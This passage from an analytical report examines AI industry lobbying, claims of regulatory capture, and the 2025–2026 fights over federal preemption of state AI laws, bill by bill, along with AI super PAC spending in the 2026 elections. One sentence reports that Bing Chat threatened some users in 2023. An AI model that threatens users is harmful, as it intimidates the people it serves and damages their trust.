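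The total more than doubled in six months, mainly because Wagener changed how he added up growth. In May he assumed that AI would raise growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, worth about $120 billion, and multiplied the $120 billion by ten. In November he assumed that AI would add only about 0.15 points a year, but he let each year's gain build on the last, so the annual benefit rose from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. Compounding is the better method, which means the May figure would have been a poor guide for Congress.

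News outlets repeated the number with few of these qualifications, though CFO Dive noted that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In December, S&P Global (2025) reported CCIA's claim that a ten-year pause would save $600 billion. A year later, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the estimate could persuade the next Congress.

In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the figure is help for allies. A legislator who already wanted preemption could now also claim that it would reduce the deficit, though no one has shown that the figure changed a vote.

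### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Two academic studies have tried to describe more generally how AI companies influence regulation. In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts. The channels they identified included agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss), managing the information that reaches officials, academic capture, media capture, and "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people they admire. Such interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record, but they rely on what experts believe happens, and experts can share a mistaken belief.

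*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, the movement of staff between government and industry, funding of research, retaliation against critics and the promotion of AI without evidence. Two researchers then independently read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. They agreed on every mechanism in 21 articles, on at least one in another 44, and on none in the remaining 35. After discussing their differences, they settled on 249 instances.

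Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. In an online summary, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 as coming from around these events, but in the paper they say this only of the 75 Reuters reports. The two sets of articles gave very different results.

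| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention moves between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The Reuters column measures what reporters write about, so its low count of lobbying doesn't show that companies rarely lobby. Reporters cover copyright lawsuits and chief executives' speeches at summits, but usually not private meetings about a definition. This may be why the two largest categories were evasion of existing law and attempts to influence public debate. The number of instances per article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, but that could reflect a change in the news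 as well as in company behaviour.

Birhane and colleagues write that their study does not try to measure the extent of capture and can't show whether any of the mechanisms affected regulation. The 249 instances are therefore not proven cases of capture. Some of the categories also wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. For example, "Government adopting industry framing" could include an official who disliked red tape before meeting any company.

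The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for. One mechanism it lists is "speculative studies" that lack scientific rigour. CCIA's estimate is a good candidate, and we can check its arithmetic without knowing anyone's motives.

### The charge against large developers and safety donors

Opponents of AI regulation also accuse the other side of regulatory capture, starting with the rules that were later removed. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. A licence can keep competitors out. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 50 per cent.

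*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that these rules then protect established firms. Dickinson reasons that a few large companies care intensely about the details of a technology law, while the public that bears its burdens is scattered and gives it little attention. He adds that regulators know less than the companies do and have to ask them for advice. He thinks courts applying general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts would usually do better.

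Thierer's 2024 proposal would have banned licensing schemes, and he warned that early regulation could destroy small AI firms and open-source developers. People who share this view see the moratorium as a defence against regulatory capture. They also dispute the claim that state laws protect the public from big technology companies, arguing that Google can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules but a university laboratory may not be able to.

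The accusation extends to donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with this concern, gave an initial $3 million to Horizon, a nonprofit that places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows should not draft bills or advise lawmakers on subjects in which their backers have an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Funding a fellow is an even more direct subsidy than a lobbyist's help, because it gives a busy office an extra member of staff.

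More recently, Anthropic has been the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, according to Transformer. A critic could reasonably say that one large developer is paying for a campaign to regulate its rivals.

The charge that AI companies supported licensing to keep out competitors is plausible as to motive, but it fits events less well. Congress never created a licensing scheme. Biden's executive order required reports, not licences, and only for training runs that a small start-up could not have afforded. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing and protection from state rules, which is odd if it wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Still, a company might prefer strict rules for everyone when it expects regulation and no rules when it doesn't.

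A foundation's influence counts as regulatory capture only if the industry is behind it, but its money can still give one view of AI more staff time in Congress than that view would otherwise have. Industry critics whose main worry isn't catastrophe also have wealthy backers. Birhane's laboratory, for instance, receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate.

If donors helped bring about the rules of 2023, part of the retreat undid policies that their money had helped create. A study that counted only political spending after 2024 would miss this.

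### Prudence or delay

The term "learning period" implies that lawmakers know too little about AI to regulate it well. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that a pause would allow time for an "evidence-based national framework". Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that good policy comes from experience, and that rushing to regulate cuts the learning short. A legislature that guesses wrong about a new technology may burden useful products, miss the real danger and find the law hard to change.

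People with no obvious stake in the industry make similar arguments. Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited the lack of empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who often criticise AI companies' claims, think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster for which there is no past data. Martin Casado, who does have a stake as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once we understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

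Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect harms that are difficult to measure or have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

They also point out that companies control much of the evidence. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

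Casper and colleagues accuse some advocates of using the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They set a statement about AI beside similar ones from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a scientist who opposed climate policy in 1990, and challenge readers to tell them apart. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. A note was later added to the article that several of the writers had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't identify those affiliations.

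The criticism about missing disclosures is fair. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, because an argument that was false about cigarettes can still be true about AI. The comparison shows that industries have used this argument in bad faith, not that everyone who makes it does, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating its supporters as one group.

We can better tell prudence from delay by asking whether people who want more evidence also support rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules that limit what developers may build and rules that make developers document, test and report on what they build. A government that is unsure about the first kind has a good reason to adopt the second. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for a registry of models and for incident reporting, but doesn't say what regulators should do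 about either. R Street's original proposal also accepted transparency measures as an alternative to stricter rules.

The House moratorium does worse on this test. Its ban on "otherwise regulating" AI models would have covered state laws requiring AI developers to report incidents or publish safety plans. Chilson argued that a state could save a disclosure rule by applying it to all similar software, but that wouldn't work for a duty specific to training an advanced model. Lichfield suggests that fifty states trying different laws would be a good way to learn which work. The House bill, which came four months after Trump revoked the federal government's own reporting requirement, would have stopped most of those experiments for ten years.

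## Histories of bills: where the industry won and where it lost

Spending totals can't show whether a company changed a law, but the history of a single bill sometimes can. Political scientists study these histories using a method called process tracing. They ask who proposed the text, who lobbied on it, what changed, and what would probably have happened without the lobbying. Some evidence rules out a company's influence on a change, such as records showing that a clause was removed before the company had spoken to anyone. Other evidence comes close to proving influence, such as an email in which a lobbyist sends a legislator wording that later appears in the bill. For most AI bills, the public has neither kind of evidence and knows only what changed and who welcomed the changes.

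Since AI companies disagreed, a "win for the industry" here means a win for the firms and investors that wanted fewer or weaker state rules. Anthropic was often on the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt.

### How the moratorium lost

In May 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium, an idea that began at a think tank, into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But every provision of a budget bill has to concern federal money, and a ban on state laws doesn't obviously qualify, so Ted Cruz rewrote the Senate version as a condition on broadband grants. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to suspend its AI laws.

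The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill. Few people were paying attention to the moratorium when it passed the House, and research on other industries suggests that lobbying works best in those conditions.

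By June many more people were paying attention. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later credited the defeat to an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child-safety campaigners, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The 17 Republican governors who objected wanted to keep their power to legislate, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep laws that they enforce. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

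These people had little in common except that each had a state law, or the power to make one, that the moratorium would take away. The House text was so broad that it gave them all a reason to oppose it. Most of them would have had no reason to fight a ban limited to rules for developers of the largest models.

Blackburn and Cruz tried to repair this on 29 June. The House text barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for ten years. Their compromise cut the period to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's name or voice, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups saw that a company could use those words to challenge the laws the compromise was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell,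 moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. The outcome was clear, but the margin exaggerates how one-sided the fight was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, because by then it had no chance. Two days earlier the count had been much closer. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike, they needed only four Republicans, so Blackburn's decision may have decided the outcome. The Senate never voted on the five-year version, and a version with an unqualified exemption for child-safety laws might have passed.

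OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the largest platforms supported the moratorium and could presumably have outspent the opponents who defeated it. Their side lost, but about seven weeks after the text first appeared, it had come within a few votes of overriding nearly every state AI law without any federal rules to replace them.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of a ban on state AI rules tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 18 November 2025 Trump called on House Republicans to put the ban in the defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering it. Build American AI was paying for advertisements for a national policy at the time. But the defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which made this route harder than the budget bill, and Republican leaders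 left the ban out without a vote. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts it as the second failed attempt in Congress.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, 23 days after his appeal to House Republicans. It set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The broadband condition revived Cruz's idea of using those grants as leverage, but without a vote in Congress.

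The order was much easier to obtain than a statute, but it did much less. A president can tell the Justice Department whom to sue but can't repeal a state's law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected. By June 2026 the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would win a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

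It is unclear whether companies brought the order about. David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, defended it in public, and technology companies welcomed it. But Trump had already committed to the policy in his November appeal, and no published draft or correspondence shows who asked for which clause. The order looks like a fallback, since it followed two defeats in Congress.

The White House then asked Congress for a law. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued in its framework of 20 March 2026 that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It also argued that states should not penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law. But the framework would let states enforce generally applicable laws that protect children, including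 laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

That exemption addressed many of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, and developers of advanced models gave up very little. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, the White House mainly wanted to override laws that make frontier developers report on safety or could hold them liable for catastrophes. If Congress accepted the framework, child-safety groups might drop their opposition, leaving the people worried about catastrophic risk without their support. Just Security warns, though, that courts would have to decide what "generally applicable" means in disputes over whether a law singles out AI. A state law against all sexual images of children would clearly qualify, but a law about AI companions for teenagers might not.

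The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a third executive route. On 1 July 2026 its two commissioners voted to invite comments on a draft statement, Broadband Breakfast reports. According to the draft, federal regulation implicitly overrides laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so it isn't clear what Colorado's law would conflict with. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks before the vote, so the draft's practical purpose was probably to discourage other states from copying the original.

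### What happened in the states

California set the pattern for later state fights. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and penalties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

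New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course within a single bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Leading the Future later opposed its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Technology companies and investors asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act or make large changes. She signed it in December, about a week after Trump's executive order, once legislators had agreed to amend it.

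| Provision | Act as passed in June 2025 | After the governor's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release of a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Safety plans | Developers write and publish them | Developers write and publish them, in terms close to California's |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
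| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The amendments removed the only provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and cut the fines by 90 per cent. The companies still got a law they had tried to prevent, with a shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days. Hochul had reasons to prefer the California model even without lobbying. It may have appealed to her as a way to keep technology companies in New York, and a law that resembled California's would be easier to defend against the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A record of her negotiations is missing. If it showed that her first proposed amendments closely followed a company's letter, that would be strong evidence of influence.

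The industry did better in Colorado. The state's 2024 act required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but published his reservations and asked the legislature to revise it. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a revision and postponed the law's effective date from February to the end of June 2026. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires telling people that AI played a part in a decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

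Colorado would most likely have weakened its act even without the lawsuits, though perhaps by less. The governor had wanted changes for two years, and local businesses had lobbied for them since the act passed. Four months before Trump signed his order, the legislature had already delayed the law, and the June deadline would have forced legislators to return to the subject that spring. The lawsuits came just before the retreat and probably made the replacement weaker or easier to pass, since a legislature gains little by defending in court a law that its own governor dislikes.

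Connecticut, by contrast, enacted an AI bill at almost the same time. SB 5, which the legislature passed with votes from both parties on 1 May, covers AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont's opposition had helped to stop AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but he signed this one despite the threat of losing federal broadband money.

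Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, goes further than those of California and New York. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that it is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, which matter because a published safety plan is hard to check from outside. Companies had spent two years warning that state laws would multiply, and SB 315 made Illinois the third large state with a frontier safety law.

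California's SB 813 shows why a count of bills passed can mislead. The original bill would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. A safety campaigner could support the bill for its outside checks and a developer for its legal protection, so it would be wrong to count its passage as a defeat for the industry or its failure as a victory.

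The clearest case of federal pressure is in Republican-controlled Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

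The order of events is much more persuasive here than in Colorado. The bill met no visible opposition in its first committee, then stopped after the White House objected in writing. The letter very probably mattered, but it is evidence only of the White House's influence over Utah. To link the letter to industry influence, we would need to know whether anyone in the industry had asked for it. The pressure had little lasting effect on Fiefia's career. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

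### The rising price of preemption

As the states passed more laws, the companies had to accept more federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. The 2025 moratorium had included none. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with binding duties for the largest developers. In July they introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan published an outline of a further rewrite in November.

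| Text | What states could no longer do | For how long | What developers would have to do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce almost any AI law | 10 years | Nothing |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Enforce AI laws outside some exempt subjects | 5 years | Nothing |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Regulate how developers build models | 3 years, unless renewed | Publish safety plans; undergo an outside audit every six months |
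| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Publish safety plans; undergo a yearly audit and, for the largest firms, continuous outside assessment; obey emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Enforce laws weaker than the federal one | Full text unpublished | Also report more incidents and disclose work on AI that helps to build new models |

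Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to preemption, according to LawAI, a research institute. Trahan wrote that an AI model's new cyber capabilities had persuaded her to act. IAPP's *A view from DC* also says the draft's release so soon after Illinois passed SB 315 was probably no coincidence. A company that faces three state laws, one with compulsory audits, has more reason to accept a federal audit than one that faces none. In May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, had said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

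The draft met resistance at once. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats also objected. The July bill gave them part of what they wanted. The draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules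 for their own purchases of AI systems.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California's SB 53 was already in force, so a reader might think its duties were not new and would survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office makes the sponsors' intent clear by describing the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The July bill was therefore harsher on the states in those three areas than the June draft, because the override would never expire.

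ARI, the advocacy group, objected to the missing end date and to a timing gap. The bill would immediately stop states from enforcing their audit rules, but federal audits could not start until the Commerce Department had written regulations and licensed auditors. The department would have 180 days to write the regulations, and ARI expects the market for auditors to take years to develop.

ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to ordinary products, and the bill's text gives that fear some support. The provisions on disclosure and audits mostly refer to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a danger from frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the provision on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill's definition of a developer has no size threshold. If a state made a small company report dangerous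 errors by its medical AI, the company could argue that the FRONTIER Act overrode the state rule, even though the act imposed no duty on the company. A court might reject that argument because the provision's heading refers to "frontier AI".

Companies would gain other benefits besides relief from state laws. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million for each day a company disobeyed. But no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. After the government forced Anthropic to take models offline in June, a developer might well prefer a defined procedure with hearings, deadlines and a right to go to court. Auditors would apply a fairly permissive standard, under which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditors would be immune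 from lawsuits unless an injured person could prove wilful misconduct.

It is hard to tell which changes companies asked for. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, criticises the FRONTIER Act for dropping the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors had split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee in charge of its subject. The protections may therefore have gone elsewhere for procedural reasons. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the July bill, and CCIA wasn't one of them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that supports compulsory audits, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases preserved.

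The July text would have made federal law a ceiling in the three areas. Trahan's November outline would instead preempt weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, the July text would have stopped New York from enforcing its 72-hour deadline. Under a federal floor, New York could enforce it, and developers that operate nationwide would have to meet it.

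A floor would therefore deny the companies most of what they wanted from preemption, because they would have to meet new federal duties as well as the stricter state ones. At the panel Keith covered on 1 December, Matthew Schruers, who runs CCIA, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach. A floor could produce that approach only if the federal rules were strict enough that states saw no need to exceed them.

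By then Democrats had won the midterm elections, and from January they would not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer version before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Either version would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. On the December panel, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

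### Orders, votes and amendments

The industry appears to have done much better with the executive branch than with votes. It got the executive order, the March framework, the FTC's draft, the lawsuit against Colorado and the letter to Utah. The industry lost the Senate's only vote on preemption 99 to 1.

But an executive order needs only one signature, while most proposals in Congress fail no matter who supports them, so some difference in the success rate was inevitable. The difference in results is much smaller. By early December 2026, none of the federal executive actions had led a court to strike down a state AI law. Where these actions had any effect, they did so by frightening or persuading state politicians. Of the five states in these histories that acted on a major AI bill after the December 2025 order, Utah, the only one under Republican control, dropped its bill. Colorado weakened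 its law, while New York, Connecticut and Illinois went ahead.

Publicity and the breadth of a proposal predict these results better than the branch of government does. A ban on nearly all state AI laws lost once people knew about it, while narrower changes, such as smaller fines in New York, got through. The industry also won some votes. The House voted for the moratorium in May 2025, when few members had noticed it, and Colorado's legislature voted for the weaker law. The industry's defeat on the defence bill amendment came without a vote.

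The other claim, that companies are better at weakening bills than at stopping them, fits the best-known cases fairly well. New York and Colorado ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures first passed, and California's law is weaker than it might have been. The bills blocked outright were SB 1047 and Utah's HB 286, and in each case a governor or the White House intervened. In Connecticut, the industry asked for a veto and didn't get one.

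Well-known cases are a biased sample, however. A bill usually becomes well known by passing at least one chamber, so a list like this one leaves out those that companies killed early. About 1,000 of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 did not become law that year. Most of them probably died for the usual reasons, such as a lack of time or interest. But if lobbyists stopped even one in 20, that would be about 50 bills, far more than they are known to have weakened. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies often weaken bills that are likely to pass, but not the claim that they seldom stop other bills.

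The table gives each result from the point of view of the firms and investors that opposed state rules.

| Case | Who decided | Result | Evidence that lobbying mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Governor | Win, then a narrower law in 2025 | Moderate: companies opposed it openly, but the governor gave his own reasons |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Senate, 99 to 1 | Loss | Company support was not enough |
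| Ban in the defence bill, 2025 | Republican leaders in Congress | Loss without a vote | Advertising and presidential support were not enough |
| Executive Order 14365, 2025 | President | Partial win; no state law struck down | Weak: the president already favoured the policy |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Governor and legislature | Compromise; fines cut by 90 per cent | Moderate: changes matched companies' interests, but the negotiations are private |
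| Utah HB 286, 2026 | State Senate, after a White House letter | Win | Strong for the White House; none known for companies |
| White House framework, March 2026 | White House | Partial win; only a request to Congress | Weak |
| Colorado AI Act, 2026 | Legislature and governor | Win; weaker replacement | Moderate: xAI sued, but the retreat had already begun |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Legislature and governor | Loss | CCIA's request for a veto failed |
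| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Legislature | Loss; outside audits required | Little public evidence either way |
| FTC statement, July 2026 | FTC | Undecided; a draft | Weak |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No vote yet | Compromise; preemption in exchange for federal duties | Unclear who asked for which change |
| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | No vote yet | Loss if enacted; stricter state laws survive | The change went against the companies that wanted one national standard |

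## The 2026 elections: what the super PACs spent and what it bought

The fight over preemption will pass to the Congress that meets in January 2027, and two rival groups of AI donors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who was elected to it. Leading the Future, which opposes state AI rules, backed dozens of winners, mostly in seats their party was almost certain to hold. It lost most of the riskier races it spent money on. In the race it spent the most on, it helped defeat Alex Bores, the main Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, but the winner had also sponsored the act.

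### The crypto model and the donations of 2024

Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Sledge describes the plan in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) as building up a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 the crypto industry spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had often criticised it as chair of the Banking Committee, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said the lesson for other politicians was that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", as White recalls in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

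Ohio's politics could explain Brown's defeat without Fairshake's spending, since Trump carried the state by 11 points in 2024 and Brown lost by about four. Armstrong's lesson depended on crypto money having beaten Brown, but the threat could work as long as other politicians believed it had.

Technology donors also gave to Trump's campaign and inauguration. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans. Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million to the inauguration, as did Sam Altman personally. Unlike Leading the Future's advertisements, this money came early enough that it could have influenced Trump's decision to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, before most of Musk's money and all of the inaugural gifts arrived. Musk had also supported California's AI safety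 bill, SB 1047, so it seems unlikely that he gave in order to deregulate AI.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fit the suspicion better. They endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing his positions on AI and crypto among their reasons. Even so, they seem to have picked a candidate who already agreed with them. Their money may have helped him win and may have led him to listen to them afterwards, but it doesn't explain why he held those positions.

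### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future gives to Republicans through a committee called American Mission and to Democrats through one called Think Big. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The network announced more money than it appears to have received. Early reports such as Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Greg Brockman with $50 million, but he and his wife gave $25 million and later withheld a second $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to filings that Stan cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported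 $100 million tied to their firm, a total that may include donations in the firm's own name.

The White House disliked the plan to help Democrats as well as Republicans. According to Popular Information, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face" in October 2025. The donors and the president both wanted to override state AI laws, but they weren't working as one campaign.

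Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First has a similar structure, with one committee for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Anthropic doesn't allow its money to pay for election advertising, but its money can still help the nonprofit buy such advertising by covering other campaigns, which leaves more of other donors' money for elections.

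Meta set up its own committees. Its American Technology Excellence Project is meant partly to counter state AI rules, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Another, Meta California, planned to oppose state lawmakers it considered unfriendly to AI, according to Democracy.News. These committees were mainly meant for state races, which counts of spending on Congress leave out.

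Guardrails Alliance joined in June 2026. It presents itself as a group of workers and activists who want stricter rules, and it campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry. Public First is a less obvious choice for people who want stricter rules, because it depends so heavily on one large developer and does not always support the candidate who wants the most regulation. In North Carolina, its Democratic committee spent $1.6 million in the last week of a primary to help Representative Valerie Foushee fend off Nida Allam, a progressive who promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) objected that both AI networks were opposing candidates like Allam.

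### Advertisements that left out AI

Voters could easily have missed what these groups wanted. The Los Angeles Times describes one advertisement that quoted Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, and another that praised Val Hoyle of Oregon, whom Leading the Future supported, for standing up to drug companies. In the Illinois primaries, both networks' advertisements mostly promised resistance to Trump and only occasionally alluded to AI, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Republican supported the Texas lawyer Chris Gober, and the closest it came to mentioning AI was the phrase "American technology investment".

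This is a sensible way to win an election, since few people choose a representative because of the candidate's views on preemption. But we can't infer from a victory whether voters agreed with the donors. The candidate is the person most likely to connect the advertisement with AI policy, because the candidate knows who paid for it.

### How much they spent

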